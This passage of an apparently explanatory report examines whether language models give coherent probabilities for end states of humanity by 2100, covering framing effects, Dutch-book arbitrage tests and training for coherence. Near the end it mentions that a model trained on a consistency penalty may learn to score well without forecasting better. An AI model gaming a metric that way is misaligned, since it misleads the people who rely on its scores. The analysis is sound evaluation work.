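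The lower figure for stated probabilities needs some caution because the model's 960 written answers took only eight different values, and 70 percent of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. These two add up to 1, so a model that uses them frequently will often pass the negation check just by repeating them. When the model failed the check, its two answers tended to add up to a total far from 1. A model that writes 5 percent for extinction and 95 percent for survival may likewise be using its standard figures for "unlikely" and "likely".

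Other models do better on pairs like these. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement add up to almost exactly 1. This is encouraging, but it is one of the easier checks. Jev's results show that a model can come fairly close on pairs but do worse with three outcomes.

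Li and colleagues used only one wording for each type of question. Jev's answers to two descriptions of the same complement differed by 0.060, about as much as its error for negations, so some apparent logical errors may be sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also supplied the relevant evidence and definitions of all three labels with their items. The checks work just as well for end states, but the error rates may differ, because a question about 2100 can't come with text that contains the answer.

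### Five questions about 2100, one at a time

Suppose the user from the running example now asks about each end state in a fresh conversation, writing out the definitions so that the outcomes still exclude one another. Asking separately changes some real models' answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared the probability of "A and B" with that of B alone, which it should never exceed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability of "A and B" was 2 to 3 points higher relative to that of B when the questions were asked separately. But Jev gave about the same answers whether its ten questions were asked together or separately.

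The invented model's separate answers add up to 120 percent. The table also shows two ways to bring them back to 100 (in percent):

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 5 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 100 | 20 |
| Separate questions | 10 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 120 | 35 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 100 | 29 |
| Minus 4 points each | 6 | 11 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 100 | 23 |

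The usual remedy is to divide each answer by the total, which assumes that every answer is too high by the same proportion. This gives the three catastrophes a combined 29 percent. If every answer is instead too high by the same number of points, they get 23 percent. A third option is to trust the answers for A, B, C and E and assign D, which stands for "anything else", the remainder. D then drops to 25 percent and the catastrophes stay at 35 percent. The total of 120 gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the others, and a reader who sees only the rescaled list won't know that there was a choice.

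Rescaling can also make consistent answers inconsistent. The list and the separate questions agreed on 45 percent for D, but rescaling changes it to 37.5 percent. And if the model gave 90 percent when asked whether humans will survive to 2100, that answer and its 10 percent for extinction added up to 100 percent. Rescaling lowers extinction to 8.3 percent, which brings the total to 98.3.

When Li and colleagues rescaled Jev's three separate answers to add up to 1, the average gap between those answers and its multiple-choice answers grew slightly, from 0.091 to 0.096. For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, the gap shrank from 0.131 to 0.085. In both cases, the rescaled distribution still differed from the one the model gives directly.

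### Splitting one catastrophe into three

Psychologists found totals above 100 percent in people long before there were language models to test. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) explains them by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of one description against another is its share of their combined support:

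$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The two shares add up to 1, so people should do well with an event and its complement. But a general description often has less support than its parts have together, because naming the parts brings more reasons to mind. Suppose "a lasting catastrophe" has a support of 20 for some person and "no lasting catastrophe" has 80, which gives 20 percent. If the list names extinction, disempowerment and collapse instead, their supports might be 10, 15 and 10. The total for the same event is then

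$$\frac{10 + 15 + 10}{10 + 15 + 10 + 80} \approx 0.30$$

Spelling out the parts of an event in this way is called unpacking.

Craig Fox and co-authors described a different reason why the list matters, known as partition dependence. People who divide 100 percent among options tend to start from equal shares and then adjust too little. If someone gives equal shares a weight of $w$ and their actual assessment $q$ the rest, an event that takes up $m$ of the $n$ options gets

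$$P = w\,\frac{m}{n} + (1 - w)\,q$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $q = 0.20$, catastrophe gets 24 percent when it is listed as one of three options and 32 percent when it is listed as three of five, as in the running example. If the user also splits D into four kinds of ordinary future, the catastrophes are three of eight options and their total drops to 25 percent. The five-way AI Impacts question has two bad options, so equal shares would give them 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for A, B and C in the running example.

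A researcher could separate the two effects with a third version of the question that keeps a single option but lists what it includes, as in "a lasting catastrophe, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment or unrecovered collapse". If this wording raises the probability, unpacking has an effect. If the probability rises only when the three outcomes are separate options, the number of options is the more likely cause.

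Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), offer a third explanation, in which the underlying probabilities are coherent and random errors do the rest. A person estimates how likely something is by recalling instances, and misreads each with probability $d$. An event with probability $p$ then gets an average estimate of

$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-p) = p + d\,(1 - 2p)$$

This pushes low probabilities up and high ones down. For $n$ mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the estimates add up to $1 + (n-2)d$ on average. The total is 1 for two outcomes and grows by $d$ with each additional outcome.

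An error rate of $d \approx 0.067$ would produce the invented model's total of 1.20 for five outcomes. Applying that rate to its single list of 5, 10, 5, 45 and 35 percent gives 11, 15, 11, 46 and 37 percent, close to its separate answers. So a model could have one coherent distribution and still give five separate answers that contradict it. Repeating the questions would not remove the excess, because these errors raise low probabilities on average.

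None of these accounts fully fits the evidence from real models. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14, which matches the human pattern and would correspond to $d = 0.14$. The same formula predicts that its answers to "B or C" should be too low by about 0.047, and Li and colleagues measured 0.043. But the formula also predicts that its answers to "not A" should be equally low, and they were about right on average. Support theory predicts that "B or C" gets at least as much as "not A", but both Jev and Qwen3.8-27B gave "B or C" 5 to 6 points less. This was not a strong test of unpacking, however, because the definitions in every prompt had already named all three labels.

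The most direct evidence on regrouping comes from questions about images. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tested models that give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, then merged some of the options. The smallest model, for example, gave a 98 percent probability that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog, but only 31 percent when "upper left" and "bottom right" were merged into one option. Across 3,427 merged options, this model's probabilities averaged 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of the probabilities it gave the parts separately. In 31 percent of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most likely part had alone. For a model about thirty times larger, the average shortfall from the sum was still 5.4 points.

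For the smallest model, a kind of average of the parts' probabilities predicted a merged option's probability better than their sum did. If end states followed that rule, merging A, B and C into a single "lasting catastrophe" would lower their combined probability from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Whether text forecasts behave this way is an open question. It affects how to read Kauk's result because Kauk's question joins extinction and disempowerment with an "or", and models with this tendency would give it a lower probability than their separate answers imply.

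Noh and colleagues also found that training on correct answers made the smallest model more accurate but did not remove the gap. Training on regrouped versions of the same questions, with matching target probabilities, cut the average inconsistency from 14.8 to 5.8 points. A model trained that way on forecasts might pass a regrouping test because of that training, so passing would be weaker evidence that it has a worldview.

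### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The effect can be far larger than any of these when people estimate very small probabilities. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the results of a 2022 tournament on long-run risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw the probabilities of ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

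The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so either change could explain the difference. Someone who thinks there is hardly any chance of extinction may write 1 when the blank ends in a percent sign, but put a number in the millions in the 1-in-X blank after reading about lightning and presidents. Giving one group the examples as percentages, and another the 1-in-X blank without examples, would show how much each change contributes. FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more general problem, which is that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

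The drop from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million is only 5 percentage points, less than Jev's average error for a statement and its negation, but it is a 750,000-fold decrease. Tests on unlikely end states should therefore also compare odds. The two survey medians differ by 13.6 in the natural logarithm of the odds, while Jev's average error is 0.41, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 1.5.

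Testing both versions on Kauk's 241 models would cost little. Kauk's prompt allowed very small numbers, but few models gave them, so allowing them is not enough. The lightning and president examples might lead more models to do so.

Examples like these may work by anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate toward it. Jhang tested this in models on 50 factual quantities. Some prompts first mentioned a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, presented it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Estimates from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved almost all the way to these numbers, and were on average more than twice as high after high numbers as after low ones. For gpt-oss-120b the difference was about 3 percent, and estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved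 little.

However, a model that can recall a fact may be unaffected by the anchor, and Jhang's screening suggested that several of the models could recall many of the answers. There is no established probability of extinction to recall, so anchors may have more effect on those estimates. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced the anchor's effect on Qwen3-8B by about two-thirds but increased it on gpt-oss-120b.

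A test for anchoring in forecasts of end states could mention a random number in some prompts and a published estimate in others. A sensible forecaster might move toward the published estimate but has no reason to move toward the random number. Effects too small to change the answer may still show up in the token probabilities. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examines how an anchor changes both the answer and the probabilities of the possible answers.

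General advice in the prompt seems to matter less, at least for the average forecast. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions about near-term events to four models from 2024, using 38 prompts. The advice in these prompts included starting from how often similar events had happened, reasoning step by step, and being wary of overconfidence. The average forecast stayed between 42.7 and 47.9 percent. Only two prompts changed accuracy significantly, and both made it worse.

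The average forecast can stay the same while individual forecasts spread out. Forecasts were typically 11.9 points from 50 percent under a prompt that warned against anchoring and 19.9 points under one that asked for Bayesian reasoning. An instruction that makes forecasts more extreme could cut the probability of an event by a large factor if the model already considers it very unlikely. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also found that adding an irrelevant remark, a user's gut feeling, to the prompt made models' forecasts less coherent.

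### People have framing effects too

A model may have beliefs about the future even if its answers change with the wording of the question. FRI's college graduates changed their answer by a factor of 750,000 between two question formats, though most of them probably believed that extinction this century is unlikely. We can't infer much more than that about their beliefs from either number. Similarly, a model's answer of 5 percent may reflect a belief that extinction is unlikely, but it isn't good evidence that the model believes the probability is 5 percent.

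The parts of a model's answer that stay the same under rewording are a better guide to what it might believe. In the running example, the single list and the separate questions both rank D first, then E, then B, with A and C tied for last. Both also put the probability of a lasting catastrophe below 50 percent. But the probability of extinction is 5 percent in one and 10 percent in the other, so an honest report would give the range. Words such as "unlikely" may express beliefs this coarse as well as numbers do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that the numbers models attach to such words are close to the numbers people attach to them over most of the scale.

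The comparison with people is limited because we have other evidence that people hold beliefs, including how they act on them. For models, the pattern of errors can at least help show whether one distribution lies behind the answers. If the invented model has a coherent distribution and misreads it at a constant rate, as Costello and Watts propose for people, its probabilities for any event and its complement should add up to 100 percent on average. Splitting its five end states into eight should raise the total from 120 to about 140 percent. If the totals instead varied without this pattern, it would be hard to argue that a single distribution produced them.

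## Finding contradictions across many linked questions

When the user asked about the five end states one at a time, the invented model's answers added up to 120 percent. That contradiction is easy to spot, but with thirty or a hundred linked questions, a contradiction can involve several answers at once, and someone who checks one rule at a time may miss it. A theorem from the 1930s gives a single test for the whole set of answers.

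### De Finetti's theorem

Each stated probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. The invented model's separate answer for extinction is 10 percent, so a ticket on extinction costs 10 cents, and a bettor can buy or sell at that price. A bettor who sells one ticket on each of the five end states collects 10, 15, 10, 45 and 40 cents, or 1.20 dollars. Exactly one end state happens, so the bettor pays out 1 dollar and keeps 20 cents whichever it is, which makes the five sales a Dutch book against the model's answers.

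Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on this result, using the fact that a finite set of stated probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them.

Half of the theorem is easy to see. If a distribution agrees with all the prices, each ticket costs what it pays on average under that distribution, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero. No combination can make money in every outcome, because its average profit would then be above zero. The other half is less obvious but more useful for testing. If nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of answers, no other check of those answers can find a contradiction.

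The bets are only a way to measure how badly the models' answers conflict. The models aren't trading, and nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

### From questions to bets

Suppose the user also asks for the probability of "A or B" (extinction or permanent disempowerment), and the model answers 12 percent. To test all six answers together, a researcher lists the events and works out the most detailed outcomes they distinguish, called atoms. Six yes-or-no questions could have 64 combinations of answers, but the definitions here allow only five, one for each end state. If the list also included "machines outperform people at every task before 2060", each end state would split into one atom with such machines and one without, for a total of ten.

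The researcher then records which atoms belong to which events. This table is the incidence matrix, with a 1 wherever the event happens:

| Event | Stated probability | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extinction | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: disempowerment | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: unrecovered collapse | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: anything else | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
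| E: lasting flourishing | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $M_{ij}$ be the entry for event $i$ and atom $j$, $p_i$ the stated probability, and $b_i$ the stake on event $i$, which is negative when the bettor sells. If atom $j$ happens, that bet earns $b_i(M_{ij} - p_i)$. The arbitrage profit is the most that a bettor can guarantee:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

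The stakes need a limit because doubling every bet would double the profit. To find the best stakes, a computer maximizes the guaranteed profit $z$, with the constraint that the bets earn at least $z$ in every atom. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly unless the number of atoms is enormous.

With only the five separate answers, the best bettor splits the dollar evenly and sells a fifth of a ticket on each end state. The guaranteed profit is $(1.20 - 1)/5 = 0.04$ per dollar staked. The sixth answer creates a better opportunity, because "A or B" costs 12 cents while A and B cost 25 cents separately. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on "A or B" and sells a third of a ticket on each part:

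| Bet | If A happens | If B happens | If C, D or E happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "A or B" at 0.12 | +0.293 | +0.293 | −0.040 |
| Sell A at 0.10 | −0.300 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Sell B at 0.15 | +0.050 | −0.283 | +0.050 |
| Total | +0.043 | +0.043 | +0.043 |

The profit is $0.13/3$, or about 0.043, in every case. This is only slightly higher than before, although the new contradiction looks much worse because the model gives "extinction or disempowerment" a lower probability than disempowerment alone. The measure reflects only the best use of one dollar, and a bettor who divided the dollar between the two Dutch books would earn an amount between their two profits. A profit of 0.04 can therefore come from one contradiction or from twenty of the same size.

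### The nearest coherent answers

Arbitrage profit also has a second meaning, which is easier to interpret. Imagine an opponent who wants to keep the bettor's profit down and may choose any distribution $\pi$ over the atoms. The bettor's average profit is then

$$\sum_i b_i \Big(\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i\Big)$$

The bracket is the gap between the probability that $\pi$ gives event $i$ and the one the model stated. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games of this kind, the outcome is the same whether the bettor or the opponent has to choose first. If the opponent goes first, the bettor puts the whole dollar on the event with the largest gap. The opponent's best choice is therefore the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible:

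$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_i \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i\Big|$$

This second version of the problem is called its dual, and it gives the remaining half of de Finetti's theorem. If the profit is zero, some distribution has no gaps, so it agrees with every answer.

An arbitrage profit of 0.04 thus means that at least one answer must change by 4 percentage points or more for the set to be coherent. Subtracting 4 points from each of the five separate answers gives the nearest coherent set. With the sixth answer included, A falls to 5.7 percent, B to 10.7, and "A or B" rises to 16.3. The other three share the remaining 83.7 percent, and several ways of dividing it are equally near. C, for example, can be anything from 5.7 to 7.3 percent.

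The nearest set may not be the best estimate, because distance is measured in percentage points. A model that put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked one way and 1 in 15 million when asked another, as the college graduates in FRI's surveys did, would allow a profit of only 0.025, the same as a model that answered 50 percent and then 55 percent.

### Consistency checks before the full method

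Researchers first tested consistency rules one at a time. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors where nobody knows the right answer. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which. Even Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, was inconsistent. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percent, when it should have made no difference.

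Fluri and his co-authors then tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. Some questions were about events as late as 2050. The table gives the share of cases with what they called a strong violation.

| What the answers should satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
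| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: $P(X \mid Y)P(Y) = P(Y \mid X)P(X)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The last row is hard to compare with the others because of how violations were scored. Any score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. For negation, this meant that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100 percent. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the gap between the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counted.

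Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent by having them write out the opposite question and answer both. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent for negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent for paraphrases. Violations of Bayes' rule also rose, from 58.8 to 68.6 percent, but this is a difference of only five out of 51 sets of questions and could be noise. If GPT-4's answers had all come from one underlying distribution, answering the opposite question as well should have reduced violations more widely.

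Paleka later led a larger study with Tramèr as an adviser, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), which put all violations on a common scale. It also used a bettor's guaranteed profit as the score, but this bettor trades with an automated market maker whose opening price is the model's probability. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. The logarithms make the score sensitive to small probabilities. Answering 1 percent and then 4 percent to the same question scores about 0.01, about the same as answering 50 percent and then 60 percent. The study counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

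This measure suits unlikely end states better than one in percentage points. A model that answered 5 percent and then 1 in 15 million would score 0.051, about twenty times as much as one that answered 47.5 percent and then 52.5 percent, although both pairs of answers differ by about 5 percentage points.

The study covered ten checks and eight models, some tested with two styles of prompt. Two groups of questions, one from forecasting websites and one from news articles, had known outcomes, so the researchers could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). They also had GPT-4o write 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the EU, and turned them into 3,000 sets of linked questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o failed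 on these sets, and how strongly each kind of inconsistency correlated with forecasting error across models.

| Check | GPT-4o failures, 2028 questions | Correlation with error, website questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and not X add up to 1 | 49% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases agree | 37% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| X is no likelier than anything it implies | 7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
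| X plus Y equals "X or Y" plus "X and Y" | 46% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "X and Y" fits within the limits set by X and Y | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "X or Y" fits within the limits set by X and Y | 36% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "X or Y" equals X plus "Y but not X" | 58% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| X times "Y given X" equals "X and Y" | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 65% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| X equals the average of "X given Y" and "X given not Y", weighted by the chances of Y and not Y | 35% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
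| All checks together | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules for conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy, while negation was useless on the news questions. A model can pass the negation check by subtracting its first answer from 100, but it is harder to get conditional probabilities right without some idea of how two events are connected. This would explain the pattern, but there were only about a dozen forecasters, and several were the same model with a different prompt. Better models also tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, not far below the correlations for all the checks combined. A second inconsistency score, based on standard deviations instead of profits, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

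The 2028 questions are the closest these checks have come to the long-run future, but they cover ordinary politics and economics only a few years ahead. Nobody can yet show that models with consistent answers about end states forecast those end states more accurately.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

The prices after the bettor's last trade are coherent, so they also serve as a repaired set of probabilities. For the invented model's five separate answers, the best trades multiply the odds of every end state by the same factor, about 0.77. The repaired answers are 7.9, 11.9, 7.9, 38.6 and 33.8 percent, and the three catastrophes add up to 28 percent. Dividing each answer by the total put the catastrophes at 29 percent, and subtracting 4 points from each answer put them at 23, so the repair again depends on the measure of distance.

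Logarithmic scoring gives a forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. Added up over the five questions, the repaired answers score 0.026 better than the originals whichever end state occurs, so we already know they are better by this standard. But the gain is tiny, about 0.005 per question, and it applies only to the total. If humans do go extinct, the repaired 7.9 percent will score worse on the extinction question than the original 10 percent. The guaranteed gain is also not evidence that the true probability is near either figure.

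Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that automates such repairs. It takes a question, generates linked ones, asks GPT-4o mini all of them and returns the repaired answer to the original question. It can also repeat the procedure on the repaired answers. Even then, its answers may still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives a question 50 percent, its paraphrase 60 percent, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70 percent. The forecaster compares each question only with the next one, so it returns about 55 percent for the first question and 65 percent for the second.

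In practice, the repairs made forecasts more consistent on the rules they used, and more rounds improved this consistency further. They did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. Similarly, the user in the running example could force the probabilities of the five end states to add up to 100 percent and still get contradictory answers about their causes.

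### Fourteen questions about one stock

Checking ten rules separately can miss contradictions that appear only when many answers are combined. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar applied the full linear program to 15 models. They used stock returns, where the logical relations between events are exact. Their sample covers two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days.

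For each stock-day, the researchers gave the model the previous 60 daily returns without the company's name. The next day's return, measured in standard deviations, had to fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the researchers asked about each in a fresh conversation. Their experiments used 365,100 answers in total.

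The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the second meaning of arbitrage profit, at least one of the Mistral model's 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make the answers consistent. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models gave answers to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

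One of the worse examples has the same structure as the invented model's mistake about "A or B". A model gave 40.00 percent to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33 percent to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67 percent to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 78.33 percent, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.011 by buying bets on the two smaller ranges and selling a bet on the full range.

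The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence distinguished the models far better than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. A single forecast's score depends heavily on luck in the outcome, which doesn't affect whether forecasts contradict each other.

### Links and context

Questions about combinations of events made the answers less coherent. With two stocks in the prompt, adding 16 questions about their joint outcomes raised the profit by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the basic test. But adding questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size.

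Each linked set contained one event and all the pieces that make it up, such as "stock A falls sharply" and that fall combined with each of four ranges for stock B. In the dispersed sets, the pieces belonged to different events, so they had no total to match. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days. This is a bad sign for tests of worldviews, which depend on such links. A comparable set for the running example would contain the probability of disempowerment and the probabilities of disempowerment combined with an early, a late or no arrival of machines that outperform people.

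The researchers also changed the prompt while keeping the same 14 events. All of these results are for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often each range occurred in the last 60 days | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
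| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers per question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal remark | Usually higher, up to about ten times |

The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70 percent. The largest increases came from two other remarks, one from a user who felt really optimistic and one from a user who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent. The second increase would make sense if the model moved every answer slightly toward 70. For example, if the coherent answers for the five end states are 5, 10, 5, 45 and 35 percent, moving each a tenth of the way to 70 gives 11.5, 16, 11.5, 47.5 and 38.5 percent, which add up to 125 and allow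 a profit of 0.05. Users who ask a chatbot about human extinction often mention their fears or an article they have just read, so it is worth also testing how headlines and remarks affect answers about end states.

Averaging helped little because 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Answers about existential risk were much noisier in Kauk's data, so averaging may help more with those questions.

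The near-zero profit with all 14 events in one prompt has two possible explanations. The model may have a coherent distribution that it doesn't use when given only one question. Or it may have no such distribution and adjust the numbers to fit together when all the events are in one prompt, which takes only arithmetic. Asking about all 14 together in several different prompts could help distinguish these explanations, because a model that makes up a new coherent set each time should give different sets.

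An appendix extends the test to returns on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the 0.0021 for the next day, but they did not increase from 2 years to 10. The prompts for these longer horizons also included an instruction to assume that the stock would still be trading, which may have caused some of the difference. More importantly, a stock's return on one day in 2035 is much the same kind of quantity as its return tomorrow, and forecasting it doesn't require a theory of how the world will change. The results show that researchers can measure coherence long before the outcome is known, but they provide little evidence of how coherent models are on end states.

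Nobody appears to have run the full method on end states, though it would be cheap. Five end states can be combined into 30 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Asking Kauk's 241 models about each event five times would take 36,150 requests and cost about 380 dollars at the prices Kauk paid.

### Coherence without insight

A model could get a perfect score in such a study with no ability to predict the future. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster's probabilities are coherent on any set of events.

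The answers to all 30 questions follow from five numbers by addition, so a model that has only memorised a list can also pass. To tell such a model from one with a worldview, a researcher has to add events the list doesn't cover, such as when certain machines arrive or whether a treaty holds. Each added event multiplies the number of atoms, so a memorised list soon stops being enough.

Simple rules are even easier to pass, since a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything satisfies the checks for negation and paraphrases, as Paleka and colleagues point out. With five end states, answering 50 percent to each gives a total of 250 percent and a profit of 0.30. A profit therefore means little without the list of questions behind it. Someone who asks only about extinction and survival may find no profit in a model that contradicts itself badly on other questions, and two models' profits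 can be compared only if both models answered the same questions.

The choice of questions affects how many contradictions a test finds, even in models that rarely fail. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies when they searched for chess positions likely to produce them instead of using random ones. Random questions about end states could likewise miss the worst contradictions.

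End states are also harder to define than market returns. The boundary between returns of 0.99 and 1.01 standard deviations is exact, but "taken control of humanity's future for good" is open to interpretation. If a model interprets these words differently in two conversations, its answers are about different events and the incidence matrix is wrong. The linear program would then report a profit even though each answer might be reasonable. For end states, researchers should ask the model to explain how it understood each question, at least in the cases that produce the largest profits.

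### Training models to be coherent

Developers could also use the arbitrage profit in training, because calculating it doesn't require knowing how events turn out. Andrews proposes to generate sets of linked events, ask a model for their probabilities and penalise it in proportion to the profit. Each event would appear in several wordings, so disagreement between paraphrases would add to the penalty, and a second model could look for questions that are likely to expose contradictions. He suggests giving the model one role for each set, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. If a model gives one distribution over end states as a cautious analyst and another as a hopeful futurist, each could be coherent, and the test would not show which of them, if either, is the model's own.

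Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for such training in *Position*. They blame several failures of language models on specifying and evaluating outputs one at a time, and recommend optimising for consistency between related outputs instead. The stock experiments offer some support, since GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it saw all the events together. Training might teach a model to think of the related events itself when someone asks about only one of them.

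Training a model to forecast better can also make it more coherent, even if the training doesn't reward consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding it only for correct answers and well-judged probabilities. Its forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated, and they also did better on the consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues.

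Penalizing incoherence alone doesn't ensure that a model's probabilities are accurate. The penalty is zero if the model gives all atoms equal probability, and also if it is certain of any one of them. Andrews wants to combine the penalty with other training signals, because a coherent model's probabilities could still be terrible. Known outcomes can supply another signal for questions about stock prices or elections, but there are none for questions about end states, so the training could make a model's answers agree with one another without bringing them closer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues similarly warn that a model may learn to do well on a consistency metric without becoming a better forecaster.

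Users might also trust such a model more than they should, because contradictions are among the few warning signs they can see for themselves. A developer could keep some of this evidence by leaving end states out of the coherence training. If a model trained for coherence only on weather, sport and stock prices then gave coherent answers about 2100, including on kinds of links the training never covered, it would at least have learned something more general than the test. The earlier prompts and repairs didn't carry over from one rule to another, which suggests that this won't happen easily.

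## Checking dates, conditions and causes against each other

A model that has only memorized its probabilities for the five end states will struggle with questions about dates, conditions and causes, because the list doesn't contain the answers. For instance, the list gives the probability of extinction by 2100, but not by 2050, and not on the condition that machines never outperform people this century. The model's answers to such questions still have to agree with the list and with one another, which is hard without a theory to derive them from.

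### Extinction by 2050 and by 2100

The probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050, because the later date includes the earlier one. This rule is easy to follow and leaves a lot open. Suppose a model puts extinction by the end of 2100 at 10 percent, as the invented model did when the user asked about it separately. The yearly risk is the chance of extinction during a year, given that humans are alive when it begins. If it has the same value $r$ in each of the 74 years after 2026, then $(1-r)^{74} = 0.90$, so $r$ is about 0.14 percent. The probability of extinction by the end of 2050 is then

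$$1 - 0.90^{24/74} \approx 0.034$$

Another model might also give 10 percent by 2100, but 8 percent by 2050. Its probability for the rest of the century, given survival to 2050, has to be

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.08}{1 - 0.08} \approx 0.022$$

| | Constant risk | Early danger |
|---|---|---|
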